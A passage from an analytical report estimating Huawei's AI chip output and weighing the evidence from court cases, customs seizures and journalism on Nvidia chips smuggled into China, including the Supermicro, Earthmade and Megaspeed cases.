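| Bloomberg | Not given | 300,000 | 230,000, for the 910C alone |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 Ascends in all | | 70,000 to 150,000 |

The first two estimates aren't independent, because You et al. follow SemiAnalysis on the 910C. They do so because its analysis is more detailed than the other estimates, which they know only from press reports. They suspect that the Commerce Department counted only chips made wholly within China. If so, its low figure doesn't contradict the others, and the gap between them would roughly measure how much Huawei still depended on foreign parts.

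Estimates for 2024 agree better. Three sources put 910B output at 400,000 to 450,000, although the Financial Times gave 200,000.

### Foreign parts as a limit on Chinese output

Huawei's chips need processor dies and high-bandwidth memory, and until recently much of both came from abroad. Someone who knows how many dies and memory stacks Huawei obtained can work out the most chips it could have made. A 910C uses two dies and eight stacks of memory. With D dies and S stacks, the largest possible number of 910Cs is therefore:

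N = the smaller of D/2 and S/8

The best-known figure for D is SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through intermediaries that hid who the customer was. That is enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, or about 1.1 million H100e. SemiAnalysis also estimates China's supply of foreign HBM at about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, so dies would have been the tighter limit at first. But SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can also supply dies, and the more it supplies, the more likely memory is to run out first.

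Epoch's output figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the die stock is left. Epoch puts output over 2024 and 2025 at 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together contain 1.9 million dies. If TSMC made all of these, about a million of its dies would remain, enough for 500,000 more 910Cs. More would remain if SMIC made some of the 1.9 million, and fewer if many dies were faulty or broke during packaging.

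Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C output in 2026, to about 600,000. That would take 1.2 million dies, slightly more than the remaining stock on this calculation, and 4.8 million stacks of HBM. New HBM is hard to get because the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. The main potential domestic supplier is CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the memory used to build HBM. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make around 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. For the rest, Huawei would need its stockpile, smuggled memory or another Chinese supplier.

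### Memory exports as an early indicator

Because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's HBM in South Korea, Korean export statistics can give early warning of changes in AI chip production. South Korea publishes its trade figures quickly, with partial results before the month ends. Memory sent to Taiwan mostly ends up in chips that TSMC packages, so a sustained rise in the value of Korean memory exports to Taiwan suggests that more AI chips will follow some months later. The rise doesn't show whose chips they will be, and memory prices can change the export value even when the number of HBM stacks stays the same.

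The same data are much less useful for China. Both Korean companies run large memory plants there and ship unfinished chips to and from them, and China also buys huge amounts of Korean memory for phones and computers. HBM costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, according to You and colleagues, so the 13 million stacks, at 16 gigabytes each, would have been worth only $2 billion to $4 billion over several years. South Korea sells China tens of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors every year.

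Imports of dies are even easier to overlook, because parts are worth much less than the chips made from them. Epoch estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, including its memory, and sells for more than $30,000. An intermediary can also declare dies truthfully as processors and conceal only who will use them. Taiwan's and China's records would then match.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

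Despite the disagreement about Huawei's output, it is small next to Nvidia's. Epoch's estimate of 530,000 H100e for 2025 is less than a tenth of the roughly 6.4 million H100e in Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by that October, and that figure excludes the Hopper chips Nvidia was still selling. If Huawei reached its reported target for 2026, its 910C output for the whole year would be about 460,000 H100e, or 3% to 4% of the 12 to 17 million H100e estimated from Nvidia's revenue for nine months.

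The comparison leaves out newer Huawei models and China's other chip designers, which Epoch's sales database doesn't track, so China's share is somewhat higher than this. The uncertainty matters much more for China's own total. Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's figures for 2025 differ by about 170,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for the total computing power smuggled into China by the end of that year. Analysts will also learn less from the limit set by foreign parts as CXMT and SMIC expand, because a chip with a Chinese die and Chinese memory needs no imported component that a customs office could count.

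## What criminal cases and customs seizures show

Police and prosecutors can compel banks and email providers to hand over records, question the people involved and inspect shipments, which gives them evidence that never appears in a company's accounts. Their cases are the most detailed public evidence of how banned chips travel to China, but they cover only the shipments that investigators happened to find, and courts have so far tested little of the evidence.

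### What an indictment, a plea and a seizure establish

In the United States, an indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that normally hears the prosecutors' evidence but not the defence's. The jurors need only find probable cause, a far lower standard than conviction requires. A criminal complaint, which prosecutors often file first, is a sworn statement that must meet the same standard. Both documents tend to quote emails, invoices and bank records, so their dates and sums are probably more reliable than their account of what each defendant knew.

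A guilty plea is stronger evidence, because the defendant admits the facts that make up the crime. But defendants usually get something in return for a plea, and may not contest the prosecutors' figures. One person's plea also doesn't prove anything against co-defendants who deny the charges.

A customs seizure shows where goods were on a particular day, and officers can inspect them to identify the chips inside. Their next destination is often a guess. Seized chips are evidence of a smuggling route, but they don't add to China's compute stock because they never reach the smuggler's customer.

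### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people associated with the company: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang allegedly directed a Southeast Asian firm, which the documents call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, which allegedly sent them on to China without a licence.

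According to the Justice Department, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which cites the indictment, gives the same figures and lists the chips as H100s, H200s and B200s.

If the allegations are true, therefore, at least $510 million and at most $2.5 billion worth of Company-1's purchases in those two years reached China. The smaller sum covers only a few weeks and only servers assembled in the United States. Those weeks came just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to cap exports to most countries, which may explain the hurry, although the Justice Department doesn't make that connection.

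At the server prices used earlier for Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, $510 million would buy between 13,000 and 28,000 H100e, depending on the chips. That amount, from about three weeks, is 2% to 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. An FBI official quoted in the announcement refers to "hundreds of servers". If he meant the servers in the $510 million total, they cost more than half a million dollars each, which suggests B200s. Fewer than 1,000 servers with eight B200s each would hold less than 20,000 H100e. This inference is weak, however, because it relies on a loose phrase in a press release.

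Trade records could have been accurate for every step except the last. American and Taiwanese customs would have recorded real exports to real companies, and Nvidia would probably have listed the chips in its accounts under the United States, where Supermicro has its headquarters. The documents don't name Company-1's country, so they can't show whether its servers explain any of the $3.2 billion gap between Malaysia's and China's records.

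Inspections didn't expose the diversion either. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived Supermicro's auditors in August 2025 and tried to deceive Commerce Department officials later that year, when the real servers were already in China. Supermicro's compliance staff had put some shipments on hold as Company-1's orders grew, but Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. An inspection report that places a server at its declared address therefore doesn't prove that the server is there.

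Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, a Taiwanese news report, lists the four counts as conspiring to break export controls, smuggling, defrauding the US government and obstructing justice. His sentencing is planned for September 8, 2027. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. According to Fortune (2026), Liaw's trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Supermicro stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

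Sun's plea leaves little doubt that servers went to China, but it doesn't establish Liaw's role or how much of the $2.5 billion was diverted. The trial may help show how much was diverted. Prosecutors say the defendants exchanged messages about how many servers to order and where in China to send them, and such messages could become public as exhibits.

### Hao Global and the orders that failed

The sum in a headline can be much larger than the value of the chips that arrived. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. But the local news site Covering Katy reports that Hsu and his company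 paid their supplier only $53 million, and that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth of chips reached China.

Hao Global paid about $22,500 a chip for its H100 baseboards in October 2024. At that price, $50 million would buy about 2,200 chips, and the full $160 million would buy about 7,100. Hsu and his associates also misdescribed the goods and their recipients in the shipping papers, so American export statistics probably list the chips under the wrong product or country, if they include them at all.

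The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026. Prosecutors have charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, in the same investigation. One resulting trial is on hold with no new date, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. But prosecutors say such sales were still unlicensed in 2025, when the alleged scheme took place. The dispute is over whether the exports were criminal, so an acquittal wouldn't necessarily mean the chips stayed out of China.

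Two other American cases involve few delivered chips. In one, a man who claimed to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled chips, according to the Justice Department. The purchases seem to have failed by February 2024. The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Supermicro had tipped off the authorities. Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026.

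In the other case, in Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over four planned exports. The Straits Times' *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China* reports that the first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement stopped the other two. An A100 has about a third of an H100's computing power, so the 400 chips equal roughly 130 H100e.

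### Earthmade Computer

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. His indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Lui and his alleged accomplices told manufacturers that the servers were for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to those two countries didn't need an American licence at the time, so a false statement about the final customer was enough to get the servers out of the United States.

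The 27 servers used earlier as a price check, which cost about $280,000 each, come from this indictment. A packing list shows that they left the Los Angeles area for Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice wrote to a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to China. The alleged accomplice's message links the two legs of the journey, which trade statistics can't do.

Those 27 servers make up about 2.5% of the alleged total. The best published evidence for the rest is prosecutors' claim that two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. The payments make a large trade plausible but don't show where the goods went. Even if all that money bought servers that Chinese customs then recorded as imports from Malaysia, those servers would account for only about a twentieth of the $3.2 billion gap.

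Press accounts differ on who bought the servers. The Los Angeles Times reports that Lui allegedly sold them to the Chinese government, while The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* refers only to buyers in China. Lui faces one charge each of conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering, and prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail.

### Why Singapore charges fraud

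Singapore has charged five people and six companies over server purchases. The case rests on alleged false statements to the suppliers, which include Dell, Supermicro and Asus. Deceiving a seller to obtain goods is a crime in Singapore wherever the goods end up. The defendants are not charged with breaking American export controls, because Singapore's courts don't enforce them.

Prosecutors charged the newest defendant, Shi Bingjie, in November 2026. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which relays reporting by Channel NewsAsia, describes him as a director of one company and chief operating officer of another. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the two companies bought 917 servers from a third, Aperia International. Police say they had reason to believe that Aperia obtained the servers by fraud. Shi and both companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

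A conviction could show that someone lied to a server maker without showing that any chip reached China. The authorities say that the servers went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

Judging by the price, many of the 917 servers probably held weaker chips or no AI chips at all, unless Aperia sold them far below the market price. They were worth a little over $100 million in total, or about $110,000 each, roughly a third of the price of an eight-chip H100 server. Counting them all as H100 servers would give 7,300 H100e, but the same money would have bought only about 2,600 H100e in H100 servers at full price.

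### Taiwan's count of 74 servers

Taiwanese prosecutors have published the most exact breakdown of routes. In August 2026 they charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Supermicro, with illegally exporting servers that held B300s, a later Blackwell chip. ETV Bharat's *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports To China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China (50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong) and another 56 never left Taiwan.

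If each server held eight chips, 592 B300s reached China. That is about 1,500 H100e at the B200's ratio of 2.5, which should be close enough. The quantity is small, but two-thirds of the servers went through Indonesia, a route that does not appear in any of the American cases above. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine defendants.

### Malaysia's seizures and its permit rule

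Malaysian customs made two large seizures in 2026, both at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. Officers found 72 servers labelled "computer components" on June 5 and 30 servers labelled "electric components" on October 15. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that customs suspects the same network in both cases. Officials link that network to at least five cases, together worth more than $25 million. The two large seizures account for nearly all of that value, so the other cases must have been small.

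The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, more than twice as much as the June ones. That price would fit Blackwell servers, but customs hasn't said which chips they held. It has said only that the October consignment was going from one Asian country to another. Officials haven't confirmed the final destination, though China is the obvious guess. Customs has summoned the Malaysian company involved and is still investigating.

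Malaysia made these seizures under its own rules. It introduced its July 2025 permit requirement under American pressure, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), and the June shipment had no permit. The false declarations were a separate problem, because customs law requires a true description of the goods whether or not they need a permit.

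On December 1, 2026, however, The Rakyat Post reported that the Malaysian government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips. This seems to contradict the permit rule, probably because the rule rests on a general power over sensitive exports and not on a law written for AI chips. If so, customs can stop a shipment that lacks a permit, but the government may find it harder to act against a company after the servers have left the country.

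The Malaysian government also seems to know little about who owns the chips already in the country. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them. Malaysia is separately investigating whether a subsidiary of the cloud company Megaspeed re-exported hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

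Officers found the October servers in the airport's free-trade zone, so a successful shipment might never have appeared in Malaysia's trade statistics. The seizures therefore reveal a kind of traffic that comparing two countries' records could miss, but they are weak evidence of how much of it there is. Together, the seized goods were worth about 1.3% as much as the computer systems that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in March 2025 alone.

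### Trackers in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people with direct knowledge of the practice, that US officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. The officials chose shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China, and the trackers could help them build criminal cases. People in the supply chain told Reuters they knew of trackers in servers from Dell and Supermicro.

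A tracker gives direct evidence of where a shipment went. In principle, trackers could also show how common diversion is. If officials tracked 200 shipments picked at random and ten turned up in China, they could estimate that 5% of all shipments were diverted, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If they tracked only shipments they already suspected, 5% would not be a reliable estimate of the overall rate and would almost certainly be too high.

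### How late the evidence comes

Criminal cases usually become public long after the chips have moved:

| Case | When the trade took place | When it became public | Said to have reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 2024–25 | March 2026 | At least $510 million |
| Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | About $50 million |
| Earthmade | 2023–24 | October 2026 | Over $300 million |
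| Thai order | October 2023 to February 2024 | March 2026 | Apparently nothing |
| Florida | October 2024 to January 2025 | November 2025 | 400 A100s |
| Singapore, newest charges | May 2024 to February 2025 | November 2026 | Not specified |
| Malaysia, second seizure | October 2026 | October 2026 | Nothing |

Prosecutors have good reason for the delay, since an early announcement would warn other suspects, but it seriously limits the use of criminal cases in estimating China's current computing power. If supply grows about 2.5 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then quarterly supply at the time of the shipments was about a quarter of what it is when a case becomes public 18 months later. Seizures become public much sooner, within two weeks for Malaysia's second one, but they reveal only the shipments that failed.

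### Where investigators look

The American cases all involve a person or company in the United States, partly because American investigators can question them and obtain their records. A server that a Taiwanese company builds and sells to a Malaysian buyer may fall under the same export controls, but most of the witnesses and documents are abroad. The rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai had been sold lawfully in Asia, and it became known through journalists and Gigabyte's tracing of its serial number.

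Changes in the law also affect how many cases there are. Malaysia's permit requirement dates only from July 2025, so the lack of comparable seizures in 2024 is weak evidence that few chips passed through the country then. If seizures increase after a new rule, the cause may be more smuggling, stricter enforcement or both. The number of cases also depends on companies' cooperation, since a seller that asks its customers fewer questions would give investigators fewer leads. Nvidia and Supermicro reported the Thai order, and Supermicro says that its cooperation led to the arrests of two former employees in Taiwan.

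Malaysia and Singapore are prominent in the American cases, and Vietnam and India are prominent in commercial shipment records. A country's share of the known cases in either source is not a reliable guide to its share of the smuggling. Indonesia, for example, appears in the court evidence almost entirely because Taiwan's prosecutors brought their case.

Adding up cases from different countries can also count the same servers twice, because investigators may find them at different stages of one journey. Singapore's case includes Supermicro servers that went to Malaysia, and American prosecutors or Malaysian customs could later bring cases over the same machines. Matching serial numbers would reveal any overlap, but prosecutors rarely publish them, and dollar values alone are not enough to detect it. The total would also leave out servers that nobody has found.

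## What journalists' investigations and leaked records show

Journalists can't compel anyone to hand over documents, but people in the chip trade sometimes talk to them or give them records that no court has seen. Sellers in China have little to fear from talking to a reporter, because trading banned chips isn't a crime there. Much of what outsiders know about the chips once they are in China therefore comes from the press.

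### The resale market inside China

Two American newspapers counted sellers of AI chips in the summer of 2024, and Epoch AI summarises their findings. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors active in online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Many had dozens of chips to sell each month. In August, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

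These reports show that many people were offering the chips. The number sold is less certain, because the figures come from the sellers, who have a reason to exaggerate their stock. Several shops may also be advertising the same chips if they are brokers who order only once they have a buyer. Even an exact count of sellers would tell us little about volume, because a shop selling 30 chips a month would need about five and a half years to match that one order of 2,000.

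In July 2025, the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* describes the evidence as dozens of sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. The newspaper also obtained images of packaging and installed machines with Supermicro, Dell and Asus logos. The most widely available chip was the B200.

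Contracts are better evidence than advertisements because they give prices and quantities, but a buyer can still cancel. A photograph proves only that one machine exists. The $1 billion figure is therefore an inference that depends on the sellers having delivered what they promised.

Chinese distributors sold the chips for around $489,000 per unit, about 50% more than similar products cost in the United States. Each unit was "about the size of a large suitcase" and was presumably a server with eight chips. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,040 servers holding 16,400 B200s, or 41,000 H100e. Epoch AI, which assumes that only 55% of the chips were B200s, estimates more chips (about 24,000) but almost the same computing power (44,000 H100e).

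The three months covered by the Financial Times' report include the weeks in which, American prosecutors allege, people linked to Supermicro sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. Supermicro's products appear repeatedly in the report, but Epoch AI points out that no one can tell how many of those servers came through the alleged scheme. Adding the newspaper's total to the prosecutors' figure could therefore count many servers twice.

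### Invoices and building plans

Some reporters have worked from Chinese business records instead of interviews. Bloomberg found invoices in China's tax authority records showing that Sharetronic, which sells and rents out AI servers, sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* gives the total price as $92 million, or about $299,000 per server, which is close to the $309,000 estimated earlier for a server with eight H100s.

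Bloomberg couldn't tell which chips the servers held or who had supplied them, but every possible model was under American export controls at the time. An invoice filed with the tax office is fairly strong evidence that a sale took place, because a company has little reason to invent taxable revenue. But a sale between a company and its subsidiary doesn't show how the servers got into China.

Building plans are much weaker evidence. In July 2025 Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings for data centres in western China, mostly in Xinjiang. The developers hoped to install about 115,000 H100s and H200s. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), people familiar with American investigations doubted that any network could smuggle in that many chips, and US officials estimated that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached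 China.

The officials' estimate was probably too low. The $1 billion that the Financial Times reported the same month would have bought 16,000 to 24,000 chips in a single quarter. But that doesn't make the Xinjiang plans more believable, because a developer can name the best chip on the market to win approval for a project and later install whatever it can get.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

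Journalists have looked most closely at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres. It began as an overseas unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia processors. Tom's Hardware describes the $2 billion in two ways that may conflict, as money Megaspeed had spent and as a commitment to buy chips over the following year.

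Bloomberg then compared Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's inventory of the servers at Megaspeed's sites. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, according to Thairath. But Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 GPUs.

The difference is 50,000 GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them were B200s, and estimates that together the GPUs were worth about $1.7 billion and had the computing power of 111,000 H100s. That computing power is about a sixth of its median estimate for the total smuggled into China through 2025, so it matters a lot whether the missing GPUs went there.

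They could have been somewhere else, such as in storage, on their way to a data centre or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* reports that American inspectors found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes at data centres run by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Unopened boxes could mean that Speedmatrix was slow to install the machines or that it meant to send them on.

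A difference in units could also explain the gap, because Nvidia has sometimes counted the two dies in a Blackwell package as two GPUs. If the customs figure counts dies and Nvidia's figure counts packages, then 50,000 Blackwell packages and 36,000 older chips would fit both totals, and nothing would be missing. The average price gives this some support, since $4.6 billion for 136,000 GPUs is about $34,000 each, less than the roughly $39,000 per chip that an H100 server costs. But the names of servers and racks have normally counted packages, so anyone working from customs descriptions would probably have done the same. The average price may instead be low because the declared values were too low.

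The number of GPUs that left could also be higher than 50,000, because inspections can miss a diversion, as the Supermicro case suggests. Epoch AI also quotes a report that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation of one broker's $120 million order because the order was so large. Epoch still lists those chips among the ones allegedly diverted.

Nvidia's count is also out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that the owner of a Malaysian site has ended its contract with Megaspeed and given 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that capacity could run 34,000 to 46,000 chips. As many as half of the GPUs Nvidia counted may therefore have had to move.

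ImportGenius data reviewed by Reuters show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026. NDTV stresses that these shipments don't in themselves establish a breach of American rules. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* reports that Indonesian police found rows of server racks without their GPUs when they raided a local Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026. Together, the shipment records and the raid suggest that chips arrived and later left, but neither shows where they went.

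### The claim of 240,000 chips

In November 2026 The Information, an American technology publication, made the much larger claim that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Outlook India lists the chips as H100s, H200s and some A100s, and notes that Reuters could not verify the claim.

At the centre of the network is Shanghai Century Litong, which rents computing power to Chinese AI companies. The Information connects it to Megaspeed through Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed and whose sister ultimately controlled the shareholder that founded Century Litong. The report relies on company registers for some of these links and on people who know Alice Huang for others. (She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.)

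If the claim is true, these chips had somewhat less than 240,000 H100e of computing power, up to a third of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But most of them can't have come from the Megaspeed imports that Bloomberg counted. More than half of those 136,000 GPUs were Blackwells, so fewer than 68,000 were older models such as the H100. Even if Megaspeed had sent all of these older chips to China, the network would have needed at least 172,000 from other suppliers.

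Some of the chips may have entered China lawfully. Tom's Hardware reports that Century Litong became a preferred Nvidia partner in October 2023, when Washington was about to stop sales of the A800 and H800. Distributors in China still had both in stock, and Century Litong's status gave it priority for the remaining chips. The Information's list doesn't include these models, but an H800 is easy to confuse with an H100, especially for a source speaking from memory.

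Press accounts also disagree about what the $7.5 billion covers. NDTV reports it as the value of Century Litong's purchases. Tom's Hardware appears to use it as a total for the whole network, which would include $4.6 billion imported through Megaspeed and another $2 billion through Speedmatrix. If so, the hardware can't all have gone to China, because Nvidia saw much of Megaspeed's at sites in Southeast Asia. The confusion may have arisen because The Information, according to Outlook India, described both physical shipments and remote access to data centres in Southeast Asia.

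### Servers pledged for loans

Chinese lending records are easier to check. Reuters reviewed dozens of filings in a central-bank registry of equipment securing companies' loans and leases. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* reports that companies linked to Alice Huang listed up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million. Century Litong leased up to 512 servers in 2024, and a related company in Wuhu pledged 252 modules for a loan in April 2026.

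Reuters found nothing in the filings to show that these servers held banned chips, or how and when they had entered China. One entry describes 128 servers with eight processors each, 1,024 in all, and a computing power of "989 PFLOPs". That is about 966 trillion operations per second for each chip, close to an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers and far beyond an H20's, so the servers probably held H100s or something very similar. But the H800, which was once legal to export to China, is about as fast, so the entry doesn't prove a breach.

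The filings also list more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 networking cards at one Shanghai data centre. AI servers of this generation commonly have about one such card per GPU, which suggests that the site held, or was preparing for, roughly 10,000 GPUs. The 764 servers and modules would hold only about 6,100 GPUs if each contained eight, and some of them were at other sites.

### Why the sums can't be added

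Reports on the Megaspeed case quote several large figures, and each counts something different:

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $2 billion | Chips that Megaspeed bought or agreed to buy | From 2024 | New York Times investigation |
| $4.6 billion, 136,000 GPUs | Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia and Indonesia | 2023 to November 2025 | Customs data, from Bloomberg |
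| 86,000 GPUs | Hardware at Megaspeed's sites | When Nvidia visited | Nvidia's count, from Bloomberg |
| $4.6 billion | Speedmatrix's imports from one American server maker | December 2024 to December 2025 | ImportGenius data, from the Financial Times |
| $7.5 billion, 240,000 chips | Chips that a linked network allegedly obtained for China | Since 2023 | Interviews and company registers, from The Information |
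| $270 million, 764 servers and modules | Equipment used to secure loans and leases in China | May 2024 to April 2026 | Central-bank registry, from Reuters |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts | Not comparable | Internal records, from Reuters |

The same chip could appear in most of these rows. If Speedmatrix bought an H100 from an American server maker and sent it to Shanghai, the chip would be in both import totals and in The Information's figure. It would also be in the registry if its new owner borrowed money against it. A server can appear twice within the registry, because the registry lists the value covered by each financing deal, and two deals may cover the same machine.

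The Financial Times' figure of $4.6 billion covers one subsidiary over 13 months, while Bloomberg's figure of at least $4.6 billion includes Indonesia and starts in 2023, so the two do not confirm each other. They could both be right only if Megaspeed imported little through its other companies or before December 2024, or if the true total is well above Bloomberg's minimum. The Information's figure for Speedmatrix, $2 billion, is less than half the Financial Times' figure. The origin of the Financial Times' data is also unclear, because ImportGenius does not list Malaysia among the countries whose records it sells.

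Reuters reported on December 1, 2026 that it had reviewed internal records of contracts worth $13.3 billion. This is the largest sum but the least informative about chips in China, because the records don't show hardware arriving there. In general, a contract can run for years, cover rent as well as machines, or end before anyone delivers anything.

### The blacklisting and the denials

On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that all six had some link to Megaspeed. The department cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The listing is therefore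 not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

The department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The Financial Times' import figure runs to December 2025, six months after Nvidia listed the company. A monthly breakdown would show whether server makers kept supplying Speedmatrix after Nvidia stopped.

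Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. It has also hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to Mohan's *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*. If the firm published that count with serial numbers and dates, outsiders could check it against import records and settle much of the argument over the missing 50,000 GPUs.

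Nvidia's position has changed. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. On December 1, 2026 he told leaders of two House committees that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China to the best of my knowledge". Later that day, according to lawmakers who were present, he conceded that Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally (The Irish Times, *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China*, 2026).

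WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports a narrower concession from the same session. According to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted but did not specifically say that Nvidia's were among them. The session was closed, but the committees plan to release the transcript, which should show which account is right. Huang did not say that Megaspeed was responsible in either account.

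### The rack in Shanghai

The rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai is a much smaller find than Megaspeed's missing GPUs, but the proof is stronger. A Shanghai company gave the rack's serial number in its loan papers, and Gigabyte matched that number to its own shipment to Malaysia.

A serial number identifies one machine, whereas a matching price or description shows only that two records could refer to the same one. Two companies with no apparent connection recorded this serial number for ordinary commercial reasons. Gigabyte confirmed the match despite having good reason not to, and its shares fell by nearly 6% that morning. The rack cannot be leftover stock from before the controls, because Blackwell chips have always needed a licence for China.

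Bloomberg read the serial number in the lender's filings but did not report seeing the rack. A borrower could in theory pledge a machine that was somewhere else, though a bank lending 96 million yuan has good reason to check.

No one has publicly explained how a rack that can weigh more than 1,500 kg got from Malaysia to Shanghai. Gigabyte told reporters it didn't know, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post reports that Gigabyte had obtained the export permits it needed and that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell the rack to restricted destinations.

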